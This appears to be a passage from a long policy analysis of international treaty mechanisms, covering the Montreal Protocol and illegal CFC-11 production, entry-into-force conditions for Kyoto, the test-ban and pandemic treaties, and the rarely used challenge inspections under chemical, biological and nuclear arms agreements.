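A common alternative explanation is that the treaty worked because giving up CFCs cost industry little and suited DuPont, the one company that could have obstructed an agreement. DuPont, an American chemical company, was the largest CFC producer, with about a quarter of the world market, yet CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue. It could expect to sell patented substitutes at higher prices once governments had banned CFCs, which many competitors also made.

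DuPont's behaviour in March 1988 only partly fits this account. Early that month its chairman wrote to three US senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March, and nine days later the company announced that it would stop making CFCs. Its commercial interest in substitutes had not changed in those weeks, so the new evidence probably explains the timing. The substitutes that later made the limits cheap to meet were not yet ready, and the prospect of regulation helped produce them. DuPont had largely abandoned its research on them around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, when it seemed likely again.

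The availability of substitutes clearly matters. Aircraft makers have not replaced halon 1301, which puts out fires in engines and cargo holds. Developed countries stopped producing it in 1994 anyway, because airlines could use recycled stocks. The technical panel expects those stocks to run out around 2035, give or take four years, but aircraft now in production will need halon for at least another 50 years. Methyl bromide has safer alternatives for many uses, but the parties exempted its use to fumigate traded goods against pests, and its concentration in the atmosphere has stopped falling.

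Money better explains which countries joined. China and India stayed out until the parties agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries the extra costs of complying. Developing countries also got ten more years to meet each limit if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person. The 1990 amendment explicitly tied their duties to the funding. A developing country that cannot comply because the money or technology has not arrived can notify the secretariat, and the other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until their next meeting has considered the matter. However, the fund does not explain why the parties decided in 1990 and 1992 to speed up the developed countries' own phase-out, because those countries were paying into it.

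The treaty also gave countries a reason to join by restricting trade with those that did not. Parties had to ban imports of the original CFCs and halons from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. A non-party without its own CFC industry would have found it hard to buy refrigerant. The 1990 amendment extended these bans to each newly controlled chemical by treating a state that had not accepted the controls on it as a non-party for that chemical. For HFCs the ban starts only in 2033, which may be one reason some governments have been slow to ratify the Kigali Amendment.

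The effect of the trade bans is hard to measure because nearly every country joined, leaving almost none to use them against. The record would look the same whether the threat of a ban persuaded countries to join or they would have joined without it. In 2025, for the first time, the parties suspended trade in HCFCs with a member, North Korea, because it had failed to comply.

Almost every country is in the treaty mostly because of the fund and the trade bans, and the substitutes made tighter limits bearable. Once governments were willing to act, the procedure let them tighten limits quickly and uniformly. It would probably have achieved little on its own, as the case of nitrous oxide suggests.

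### The CFC-11 that should not have existed

All parties, including developing countries, were supposed to have stopped producing CFCs by 2010. Old foam and refrigerators would leak CFC-11 for decades, but its concentration in the atmosphere should have fallen faster as those sources ran down.

In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka, of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), reported that the decline in CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. The simplest explanation was that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which suggested a source in the north. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, CFC-11 was rising together with other industrial gases in air from eastern Asia. Countries were reporting almost no production, so the team concluded that new, unreported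 manufacture was the most likely cause.

Investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam manufacturers, and several admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheap and worked well. Some also complained that the legal alternative, an HCFC, was expensive and scarce. China had frozen its HCFC use in 2013, as the 2007 adjustment required, so tightening the limit on HCFCs may have encouraged firms to break the limit on CFCs.

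In 2019 a second team traced the emissions using downwind stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. It attributed about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The Chinese government inspected factories, prosecuted some producers and promised to build its own monitoring network. The government reported finding only small illegal operations, which could not account for that much gas. Global emissions nevertheless fell sharply in 2018 and 2019, returning to about their level before the increase.

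The parties never formally found China in breach, and China's official figures showed no CFC-11 production. Publicity and China's own enforcement seem to have been enough. This was a better outcome than with the ruthenium cloud of 2017, when outside measurements also pointed to a region but the Russian government denied everything. China could blame private firms that were breaking its law, whereas Russia would have had to admit to an accident at a state company.

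Detection was still slow, with about five years between the start of the increase and its publication. It also depended on luck, because the two island stations happened to be downwind of the factories. Large parts of southern Asia, Africa and South America have no comparable station. Experts have since identified ten possible sites in five poorly covered regions. When the parties discussed the sites in July 2026, India and Saudi Arabia insisted that hosting a station was voluntary and that the stations would not be used for policing.

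Another discrepancy remains unexplained. HFC-23 is a potent greenhouse gas that forms as a by-product when factories make a common HCFC, and the Kigali Amendment requires parties to destroy it as far as practicable. The panels told the parties in 2025 that atmospheric measurements imply 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes more emissions a year than reports and estimates from industry can explain, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). They could find no new industry that would account for the gap. Some delegates questioned whether another update would be useful, but the parties asked for more analysis. The gap was still a concern when they met in Kigali a year later.

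### The 2026 assessment and the Kigali meeting

The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries kept to their current policies. The next assessment went through two drafts, an outside review and a week-long panel meeting in Geneva in July 2026. A summary was due for submission in September and the full report on 31 December, according to a timetable from NOAA, whose scientists help lead the work.

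The Antarctic ozone hole was the largest in a decade in 2026, a year after it was the fifth smallest since 1992. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that scientists blamed an unusually large polar vortex, the ring of winds that isolates cold air over the pole, and still considered the long-term recovery on track. They estimated that the hole, which peaked at 10.5 million square miles, would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had not declined since 2000. If the treaty had been written to tighten limits automatically when the hole passed a certain size, the weather could have triggered tighter limits in 2026. A panel that spends years weighing the evidence can avoid that mistake, but it is slower to react when the change is real.

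The parties met in Kigali from 2 to 6 November 2026, mainly to discuss funding. The technical panel had estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion from the Multilateral Fund for 2027 to 2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). VietnamPlus' *Ozone protection cuts Vietnam's emissions by 260 million tonnes of CO2* (2026) reports that the parties agreed on $695 million, but this may be a mistake for $965 million, the sum for the previous three years. Either amount is well below the estimate, although donors had argued beforehand that the estimate was too high and that earlier money had gone unspent.

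Proposals must circulate six months in advance, so any adjustment based on the full 2026 report would have to wait for a later meeting. If the parties meet in late 2027, new limits could bind them by mid-2028. But the secretariat is short of money, partly because some governments have not paid their contributions, and it has suggested holding these meetings every two years, among other savings. That would save an estimated $1.5 to $1.7 million a year, but a proposal that just missed one meeting could wait two years for the next.

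## Why do some treaties stay dormant until named states join?

Although adjustments under the Montreal Protocol need no ratification, the protocol itself could take effect in 1989 only because at least eleven states, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption of the chemicals it controls, had ratified it. Governments have little room to dispute whether they have met a condition like this, because the depositary, the office that keeps the ratification papers, counts the ratifications.

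Negotiators mainly use three kinds of condition:

| Condition | Example | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| A count of states | High Seas Treaty: 60 states | A few states having to pay for and run a system that hardly anyone else has joined |
| A count plus a share of the problem | Kyoto Protocol: 55 states, including industrialized states with 55% of that group's 1990 emissions | Members making sacrifices while the largest polluters do nothing |
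| A list of named states | Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty: 44 states | A state giving something up while a particular rival keeps it |

A requirement for a set number of ratifications is the easiest to meet because no particular government has to join. Governments adopted the High Seas Treaty, which protects marine life outside national waters, in June 2023. It reached the required 60 ratifications in September 2025 and took effect on 17 January 2026 without the United States or Russia. The drawback is that the requirement can be met without the states whose participation matters most. The 2017 treaty that bans nuclear weapons altogether needed 50 ratifications and has been in force since January 2021, but no state with nuclear weapons has joined it.

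### How Russia came to hold a veto over Kyoto

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of industrialized countries. It could take effect only if the industrialized countries that joined had produced at least 55% of the group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States had produced 36.1% and Russia 17.4%. At first no country could block the protocol alone, since the others had produced 63.9% even without the United States. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, countries with more than another 8.9% could block it by staying out, so Russia could now do so alone.

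| Who stays out | Share left | Can the protocol start? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| United States and Japan (8.5%) | 55.4% | Yes, barely |
| United States, Japan and Australia (2.1%) | 53.3% | No |
| United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

Russia used its position to win concessions. In November 2001 the other parties nearly doubled the credit it could claim for carbon absorbed by its forests, from 17.6 to 33 million tonnes a year. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and President Vladimir Putin said that the EU's flexibility in those talks would help Kyoto's chances. Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it took effect in February 2005, almost three years after the 55th state joined.

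In return, the other governments got Russia to join, which would bring the limits on everyone else into force. They did not get emission cuts from Russia, because its limit was its 1990 level and its emissions had fallen by about a third since then with the collapse of Soviet industry.

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 also required 55 states and 55% of emissions, but it counted the emissions of the whole world. China, the largest emitter, had about 20%, so again no state could block the treaty alone. It took effect in less than eleven months. The formula probably explains only a little of that speed. Each government chose its own target under Paris, so it had little to gain by holding out, and President Barack Obama could join without a Senate vote. China and the United States joined together in September 2016, and many others hurried to join before the American election.

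The United States has since left the Paris Agreement, rejoined and left again, but under general treaty law an agreement doesn't lapse merely because its membership drops below the threshold for entry into force. A share condition therefore keeps a treaty from taking effect with too little participation, but doesn't protect members if others later withdraw.

### The 44 states of the test-ban treaty

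The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions, however small. Governments negotiated it in a Geneva forum that decides by consensus. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) recounts that the talks ended in August 1996 without unanimity. India was the main opponent. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which approved it by 158 votes to 3, according to *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium, and New U.S. Threats* (2025) by the Arms Control Association, an American group that campaigns for the treaty. The Assembly could approve the text despite India's objection, but the treaty still needed India's ratification to take effect.

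Article XIV of the test ban treaty, reproduced in the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019), brings the treaty into force 180 days after every state listed in Annex 2 has ratified it. The drafters listed the 44 states that had taken part in the negotiations and had a nuclear power or research reactor. These included Bangladesh and Peru, although neither was suspected of wanting to test a bomb.

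The list was one of the most contentious issues in the talks, according to FAS's *Article XIV*, a commentary on the clause. It covered the five recognized nuclear-weapon states and India, Israel and Pakistan, the three states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty that were thought capable of making a weapon. Britain, China and Russia insisted on including those three. India protested that others were trying to force it into a treaty it had rejected.

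Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified. India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed. Russia ratified in 2000 but revoked its ratification in November 2023. CTBTO (2026), the body that prepares for the treaty's entry into force, counts 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. The latest ratification was Tonga's, in July 2026, but Tonga is not one of the 44 states whose ratification Article XIV requires.

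In 1999 the US Senate voted 51 to 48 against ratification, which required a two-thirds majority. Opponents doubted that the government could keep its warheads reliable without testing them, and the monitoring network was unfinished. Russia revoked its own ratification in 2023 and gave the American failure to ratify as its reason, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington. A state can withdraw its ratification before a treaty is in force, so the number of missing states can also rise, and Russia's withdrawal raised it from eight to nine.

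Several of these governments can point to another that should ratify first. Pakistan has long pointed to India, and Egypt to Israel, and Russia now points to the United States. If the United States ratified, Russia might ratify again and China perhaps would too, but it's hard to see why India or North Korea would follow.

Canada's negotiators expected delay and secured a provision for regular conferences on speeding up ratification. FAS points out that the conferences can't waive the requirement that the named states ratify. They must also agree on any measures by consensus. There have been fourteen since 1999. CTBTO's *Article XIV Conferences* notes that they have always adopted a final document, unlike many other disarmament meetings. The Arms Control Association calls them pro forma. A recent declaration, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, expresses regret at "the absence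 for many years of any further progress" among the named states that have not ratified.

### Monitoring without a treaty in force

Article XIV also forbade entry into force during the treaty's first two years, so that the signatories could build the verification system. They set up a preparatory commission, the CTBTO, to do this work, which continues thirty years later with nearly 300 staff and a budget of about $130 million a year.

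The network will have 337 stations and laboratories, of which over 90% already operate. They monitor the ground, the oceans and the air for shock waves, and sample the atmosphere for radioactive particles. Signatories receive the location, time and size of a suspected explosion within hours. The network detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

This works because monitoring needs much less consent than the ban does. A state can host a seismic station without promising to give up testing, and in return it gets data from everyone else's stations, which also help with tsunami warnings. Russia finished the last of its 32 facilities a month after revoking its ratification. Robert Floyd, the CTBTO's head, told Chernenko in an interview for the newspaper Kommersant (*Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*) that Russia still operates them and sends the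 data to Vienna.

On-site inspection is the part that stays dormant, because states can request it only once the treaty is in force. This matters for small explosions because, according to Floyd, the network can detect a blast of 500 tonnes of TNT equivalent anywhere on Earth, a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb, but will never register explosions close to zero. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries rehearsed an inspection in Namibia in 2026, though the organization does not yet have the power to carry one out.

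### Testing policy since October 2025

On 30 October 2025 President Donald Trump announced that he had ordered the United States to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The next day a UN committee passed a resolution supporting the treaty by 168 votes to one, with three abstentions, IPS (2025) reported. The United States cast the only vote against. It had also voted no before, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*. On 2 November Trump's energy secretary suggested that the president had meant experiments without a nuclear explosion, which the treaty allows.

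In February 2026 a senior American official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling, which means muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. China denies the charge, and the CTBTO replied that its network had detected nothing consistent with a weapon test at that time (Batool, *US accusations of Chinese nuclear testing reshape arms control*). This is strong evidence against a large test, but a small enough or well-muffled one could have gone undetected, and neither government can settle the matter without inspections.

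*Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing* (Schneider, 2026) argues that allegations of secret small tests by rivals justify testing again, since a country that keeps strictly to zero may fall behind if rivals are running them. The treaty would address that worry through inspections, but these are unavailable because some states, including the United States, have not joined.

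Later that February, another American official said the country was ready for low-yield tests but gave no date (Tandon, 2026, *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*). The underground blast that the NNSA, the US nuclear weapons agency, carried out in Nevada on 30 September used chemical explosives and imitated decoupling to improve detection (NNSA, 2026). The US government had still not made clear whether explosive nuclear tests would resume (Türkiye Gazetesi, *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*). Russia says it will not test unless the United States or another power does, and that it would then take proportionate countermeasures (Panamericana, *Rusia lanza advertencia sobre el reinicio de pruebas nucleares*).

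States have tested nuclear weapons only ten times since the treaty opened for signature, and only North Korea has done so openly in this century. The treaty can't be the only reason, because the Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, and both already had the results of hundreds of explosions. India and Pakistan are more interesting cases because neither has signed, yet both stopped after their tests of 1998.

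### The pandemic treaty that nobody can sign

WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it can't open for signature until they agree on an annex about sharing dangerous pathogens and the vaccines, tests and drugs that companies develop from them. It will take effect after 60 ratifications, no matter which states ratify.

KBIA's *There's a global pandemic treaty that's signed -- and in 'limbo.'* (2026) describes a disagreement between richer and poorer countries. Richer countries want laboratories everywhere to post genetic data quickly, as Chinese scientists did with the COVID-19 virus in January 2020. Poorer countries want firm guarantees before they share anything, because they got vaccines late in that pandemic. Some propose a closed database whose users would have to sign contracts with WHO. Holding back the whole agreement prevents either side from getting what it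 wants before the other does.

Negotiators must also define a trigger inside the annex, since states would have to act when they detect a "pathogen with pandemic potential". *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) quotes a draft definition that covers any pathogen capable of sustained spread between people and of causing a pandemic emergency. A few delegations told Ramakrishnan's organization, which campaigns for developing countries, that there was no reason to rush.

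The annex was due in May 2026, but a ninth round of talks ended on 13 November without a text. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the May 2027 assembly as the new target. News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* reports that further rounds will follow in January, February and March. Meanwhile, the Ebola outbreak in the Congo has continued without any of the agreement's duties in place.

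### What binds states while they wait

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a signatory's duty not to defeat a treaty's object and purpose ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to join. For a state that has ratified, the duty lasts until the treaty enters into force, provided that this is not "unduly delayed". The test ban's thirty-year wait could well count as undue delay. In theory, a country that ratified it might therefore have a better excuse for testing than one that only signed it, though no government seems to have tried the argument.

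It is often unclear what would defeat a treaty's purpose. For the test ban, the five recognized nuclear powers removed most of the doubt in 2016 by jointly stating that a nuclear test explosion would defeat its purpose. The Arms Control Association concludes that an American test would break international law. The United States could avoid breaking the law by renouncing the treaty first, but its *Explanation of vote* (2025) said only that it was "not currently pursuing CTBT ratification". The Pandemic Agreement has no such protection, because the duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose begins with signature and nobody can sign the agreement.

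States can go further and agree, under Article 25, to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force. Each can normally stop by giving notice that it won't join. The main postwar trade agreement, the GATT, ran on this basis from 1948 until the World Trade Organization replaced it in the 1990s. Russia signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investors, but never ratified it. In 2014 arbitrators still ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to shareholders of the oil company Yukos, because it had been applying the treaty provisionally.

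The test-ban treaty has no provisional application clause. Willing states could try to agree separately to inspect one another, but the inspectors would still have no right to enter China, Russia or the United States.

### Is it worth naming the essential states?

A test ban without the nuclear powers would have achieved little, since nearly all the other members had already promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers were unlikely to agree to stop testing permanently while a rival continued. If a treaty takes effect only after named states ratify it, each of them can safely ratify early without being bound before its rivals. Russia could ratify in 2000 knowing that the treaty would not bind it until the United States had ratified too.

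That safety also makes the record hard to interpret. If the treaty had required 60 ratifications, it would have been in force by about 2001, with inspections available among its members. But some of the governments that ratified might have held back if ratifying had bound them at once.

The drawback is that every named state gets a veto, which it can trade for concessions, as Russia did with Kyoto, or keep. A shorter list would not have brought the test ban treaty into force. If the drafters had named only the five recognized nuclear powers and India, Israel and Pakistan, the treaty would still lack six of the eight ratifications it needed.

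A waiver might have helped more. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean, also required every state in the region to join, and outside powers to make commitments, before it took effect. But it let any state waive those conditions for itself. Most did, and the treaty bound them from the late 1960s. Brazil and Chile ratified without the waiver, so they were not bound until they felt ready in 1994. Cuba was the last of the region's 33 states to join, in 2002.

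## Why are challenge inspections and complaint procedures so rarely used?

On-site inspections are not yet available under the test-ban treaty. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, keeping or using chemical weapons, any party has been able to demand an inspection of any other since April 1997. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, describes no case of a state demanding one, and no state is known to have done so since. Inspectors have rehearsed the procedure many times.

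### Five days from notice to entry

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can request a challenge inspection of any place in another party's territory. It sends the request to the Director-General of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the treaty, and to the OPCW's Executive Council of 41 states. The requesting state must name the country, the point of entry, the type and size of the site and the rule it thinks the other state may have broken, and supply "all appropriate information" behind the concern. It can withhold the exact location until the Director-General has to pass it on.

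The inspection then goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all Council members (31 of 41) vote to stop it because they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the treaty's scope. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in that decision, so if both have seats, any nine other members can let the inspection proceed by not voting to stop it.

Suppose country A suspects that a pesticide plant in country B, which B has never declared to the OPCW, is making nerve agent. A files its request at 6:00 on a Monday. The treaty's annex on verification, in the part titled Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, produces this timetable if the inspectors travel as fast as they can and B uses all the time it has:

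| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 6:00 | A files its request, and the Director-General acknowledges it within an hour |
| Monday 18:00 | The Council's 12 hours end; the Director-General tells B which site the inspectors want to see |
| Tuesday 6:00 | The inspectors land, at least 12 hours after B was told |
| Tuesday 18:00 | B must start recording the vehicles that leave the site |
| Wednesday 6:00 | Talks at the airport about the site's perimeter must end |
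| Wednesday 18:00 | B must have brought the inspectors to the perimeter, where they start watching the exits |
| Saturday 18:00 | B must let them in |
| Next Wednesday 6:00 | The inspection ends after 84 hours, unless B agrees to extend it |

B has five days between learning the location of the inspection and having to let the inspectors in. For the first 24 hours nobody has to record what leaves the plant, and for the next 24 B can keep the record itself. After that the inspectors can check departing vehicles, but not people or private cars.

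B can use part of that time to argue about the perimeter. The annex lets B propose a larger perimeter than A requested but not a smaller one, because the alternative must contain the whole requested area. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, expects that Syria would have proposed a much narrower perimeter than the Americans wanted, which this rule forbids. A larger perimeter keeps inspectors further from the buildings during the talks and, as Greengarden also points out, gives B more places to hide things. If the two sides still disagree after 72 hours at the site, B's perimeter stands, although B must also give access within the one that A requested.

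Once inside, the inspectors negotiate with B over what they may see, under rules known as managed access. B can remove papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit sample analysis to testing for listed chemicals or their residues. It can also have inspectors pick a set number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. In return, B must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it has covered or closed off is unrelated to the suspicion, for example by lifting part of a cover or letting an inspector look in from the doorway. A pharmaceutical company could hardly accept inspections without these rules, but the rules also help a state that has something to hide.

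The team reports what it found and how far B cooperated. The Council then considers whether B broke the treaty and whether A abused its right to request an inspection. If A did abuse it, A may have to pay some of the costs.

The parties also disagree about whether a state must exhaust consultations before it can request an inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that it must. The European Union replies that under the treaty states only "should, whenever possible" consult first, and that the negotiators chose this wording over an earlier draft with "shall". The EU seems to be right on the text, but the accused state would probably still object immediately that consultations had not been exhausted, much as Iran and Russia did over snapback.

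### What states did about Syria and Salisbury

Syria joined the convention in 2013 under threat of Western military strikes, after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus. That September the Executive Council gave inspectors a power that Trapp considers much stronger than a challenge inspection. They were to inspect any site that a party identified as part of Syria's chemical weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought this unwarranted or consultations settled the matter. The Council could not stop such an inspection, but no state ever used this power either.

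When new reports of attacks with toxic chemicals came in 2014, the Director-General did not use the treaty's own procedures but agreed with the Syrian government to set up a fact-finding mission to establish whether toxic chemicals had been used, and a second team to look into gaps in Syria's weapons declaration. The OPCW could start an investigation of alleged use in under 24 hours, according to the International Peace Institute (2017), so speed does not explain the choice. Trapp thinks governments feared the political risks, and that a failed first attempt might have damaged the procedures themselves. The new bodies got into Syria, but the member states had never negotiated their terms of reference. They therefore depended on what Syria and later Russia would accept, and opponents could easily call them biased.

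Greengarden thinks the United States missed a good opportunity to request a challenge inspection in April 2018. On 7 April a chlorine attack killed about 43 people in Douma, a town held by rebels. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites, hitting the Barzah research centre with 76 missiles. Greengarden argues that governments with enough intelligence to bomb a building had enough to request an inspection of it. Blocking a request takes a three-quarters vote of the Council, and he counts at least twelve members that had condemned Syria and supported the strikes, enough to prevent such a vote.

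OPCW inspectors had already been to Barzah under a separate Council decision, and in their two most recent inspections they had found no listed chemicals in their samples and no prohibited activity. Greengarden replies that Syria had more than five weeks' notice of the first visit and that the inspectors did not see every area. But five days might also have been enough to move some gas cylinders, and chlorine is legal to own because it has many industrial uses. A third report finding no violations would have been awkward for governments that were about to bomb the site, and more so for governments that had already bombed it.

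In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian military intelligence officer, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, a Soviet-developed type of nerve agent. Britain treated the attack as a crime. It gave Russia until the end of the following day to explain, although the convention allows ten days to answer a request for clarification. It also asked for technical assistance from the OPCW, whose experts confirmed which agent was used. Trapp notes that British officials alluded to an undeclared Russian chemical weapons programme but never made a formal complaint about it.

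A challenge inspection would not have helped Britain much. The poison and the witnesses were in Salisbury, and Britain needed no other state's permission to bring experts there. It would have had to name a site to inspect in Russia, and a laboratory that had made a few grams of nerve agent could probably be cleaned before the inspectors got in. Britain instead campaigned for the OPCW to have a new power, which its members approved at a special session in June 2018, with 82 votes in favour. OPCW staff could then investigate who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, and help other states identify attackers on request.

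### Biological weapons: two meetings and one complaint

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. Under Article V, its parties agree to consult one another about problems, and any of them can call for a formal meeting of all parties. Under Article VI, a party can complain to the UN Security Council, which may open an investigation.

Cuba was the first to use Article V. It linked an infestation of the crop-eating insect *Thrips palmi* to a US anti-narcotics spraying plane that had crossed the island with permission on 21 October 1996. According to CBRNe World's *Treaties are like roses* (2022), the case also raised the question of whether the convention covers insects used as weapons. The parties met in Geneva for three days in August 1997. According to a news report reproduced by FAS, the British chairman said that the flight and the infestation had both happened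 but that the meeting could not establish a causal link. The delegates saw no need for a field investigation. The meeting's *Report of the Formal Consultative Meeting of States Parties* (1997) records that some governments thought questions remained open, while others thought that holding the meeting had fulfilled the duty to consult. Further consultations that autumn did not settle the matter.

Russia called the second meeting in 2022, after invading Ukraine, and alleged that American-funded laboratories there were doing military biological work. According to Lentzos's *Biological weapon allegations*, its case rested mainly on an American patent, the collections of microbes in Ukrainian laboratories, a Turkish drone that could spray more than 20 litres of aerosol, and money from a US defence agency. Fewer than half of the convention's parties came to Geneva that September. By Lentzos's count,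 42 states rejected the allegations. Eight thought Russia had raised questions that deserved answers, but none joined it in accusing the United States and Ukraine of a breach. The meeting ended without a consensus on the outcome, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russia's alleged bioweapons claims have few supporters*.

The Security Council has never ordered an investigation under Article VI, but the common claim that no state has ever used the article's complaint procedure is out of date. Russia lodged a complaint with the Council on 24 October 2022. Its draft resolution would have set up a commission of all fifteen Council members to investigate and report by 30 November. On 2 November, China and Russia voted in favour, France, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, and the other ten members abstained. As Security Council Report's *Ukraine* (2022) explains,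 the three votes against did not count as vetoes because the draft was seven votes short of the nine it needed.

Several abstaining states objected to how Russia was using the trigger, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Rejects Text to Investigate Complaint Concerning Non-Compliance* (2022). Ghana wanted a "compelling prima facie case" before any investigation. Norway found it deeply problematic that the complaining state had also drafted the resolution, and Mexico thought 28 days was too short for a commission to form and report. The United Arab Emirates wanted broad agreement on what should trigger Article VI and how an investigation would run, both of which are almost entirely undefined in the convention.

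Even a well-founded complaint would have had little chance, because Article VI depends on an ordinary Council vote and the permanent members can use their veto to protect themselves and their friends. The United States voted in November 2022 even though it was one of the accused. It could not have voted on a challenge inspection against itself in the OPCW's Executive Council.

These two cases show that states do use a procedure that requires little of them. Article V sets no particular standard of evidence for calling a meeting, and the accusing state gets an audience even if hardly anyone believes the accusation. Zanders (2023), in *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, treats Russia's meeting and complaint as the escalation of a roughly decade-long disinformation campaign. If he is right, Russia used the procedure more for publicity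 than to get an answer, and other states may be more sceptical when a later government brings real evidence.

### The inspection North Korea refused

The IAEA's special inspections work differently, because the agency itself requests them. Under its standard agreement with states that have promised not to build nuclear weapons, it can request one when it lacks enough information from a state to do its job. If the state refuses, the agency's board can declare access "essential and urgent". If the state still refuses, the board can report it to the Security Council.

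In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, once, in 1990. The agency's analysis of samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, and so might have more than it admitted. American satellite photographs showed two places at the Yongbyon nuclear complex that appeared to store waste from this work. Tests on the waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made.

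Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, requested a special inspection of both places on 9 February 1993. North Korea refused, saying they were military sites unconnected with its nuclear programme. On 25 February the board gave North Korea a month to comply, and on 12 March the country announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which in May called on it to let the inspectors in but imposed no penalty. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium programme, and the inspection was postponed until the Americans had helped build much of a new power station. Construction never reached that stage, and the inspectors never tested the waste.

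The refusal still made the suspicion public and put pressure on North Korea to negotiate. But the request did not produce the missing facts, and the agency has been very reluctant to repeat it. Its only other well-known special inspection was in Romania in 1992, where a new government invited it to investigate its predecessor's secret work. After Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, the IAEA visited the site once and asked for more access for years, but never demanded a special inspection. In 2011 its board found Syria in breach anyway, on the evidence it had.

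### Why not ask?

The fear that inspectors will find nothing explains much of why governments so rarely request challenge inspections. A government that requests one has to say publicly what it suspects and where, then wait up to five days while the other side prepares. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can present their report as proof of innocence, and the Council will ask whether the accuser abused its right. The risk is greatest with small or easily moved items, such as the chlorine that may have been at Barzah. It was much smaller in North Korea, where the IAEA did request an inspection, because the waste would have been hard to remove unnoticed.

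Governments also worry about exposing intelligence sources. An inspection request goes to the accused state, whose security service may work out from the location alone which employee has been talking or which telephone line is tapped. This worry probably stops some requests before outsiders hear of them. It doesn't explain why the three Western governments didn't request inspections in Syria in 2018. They revealed which sites they suspected when they bombed them, and could then have asked to inspect the remains, or similar sites, without giving away much more. Intelligence agencies can also share selected material, as the United States did when it showed the IAEA's board its photographs of Yongbyon.

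States may also fear retaliation in kind, since a state that demands entry to a rival's laboratory can expect a demand to enter one of its own. The United States took this seriously enough that its 1998 act implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the treaty gives states no right to refuse. But fear of retaliation is probably not the main obstacle. Special inspections are about as rare as the other procedures, even though the IAEA, which requests them, has no secret plants that a state such as North Korea could demand to inspect in return.

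In most of the actual cases, states chose other procedures because they were easier. Britain could learn what it needed from samples in Salisbury, and the fact-finding mission could work in Syria with the government's consent. Since 1997, IAEA inspectors have also been able to visit more places at a day's notice or less in states that accept an additional agreement, usually without accusing anyone. But these alternatives often need the consent of the suspected state, so they are weakest where a challenge inspection would be most useful.

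Short-notice inspections are common where asking for one is not an accusation. Under the Vienna Document, which sets military confidence-building rules for Europe and its neighbours, each state must accept up to three inspections a year of areas where it has troops. For decades governments routinely used these quotas to inspect friendly states as well as rivals, and nobody was embarrassed when an inspection found nothing. This suggests that the accusation is a large part of what puts states off challenge inspections, more than the short notice or the presence of foreign inspectors on a base. However, Vienna Document inspections cover troops and tanks, which are much less sensitive than a weapons laboratory.

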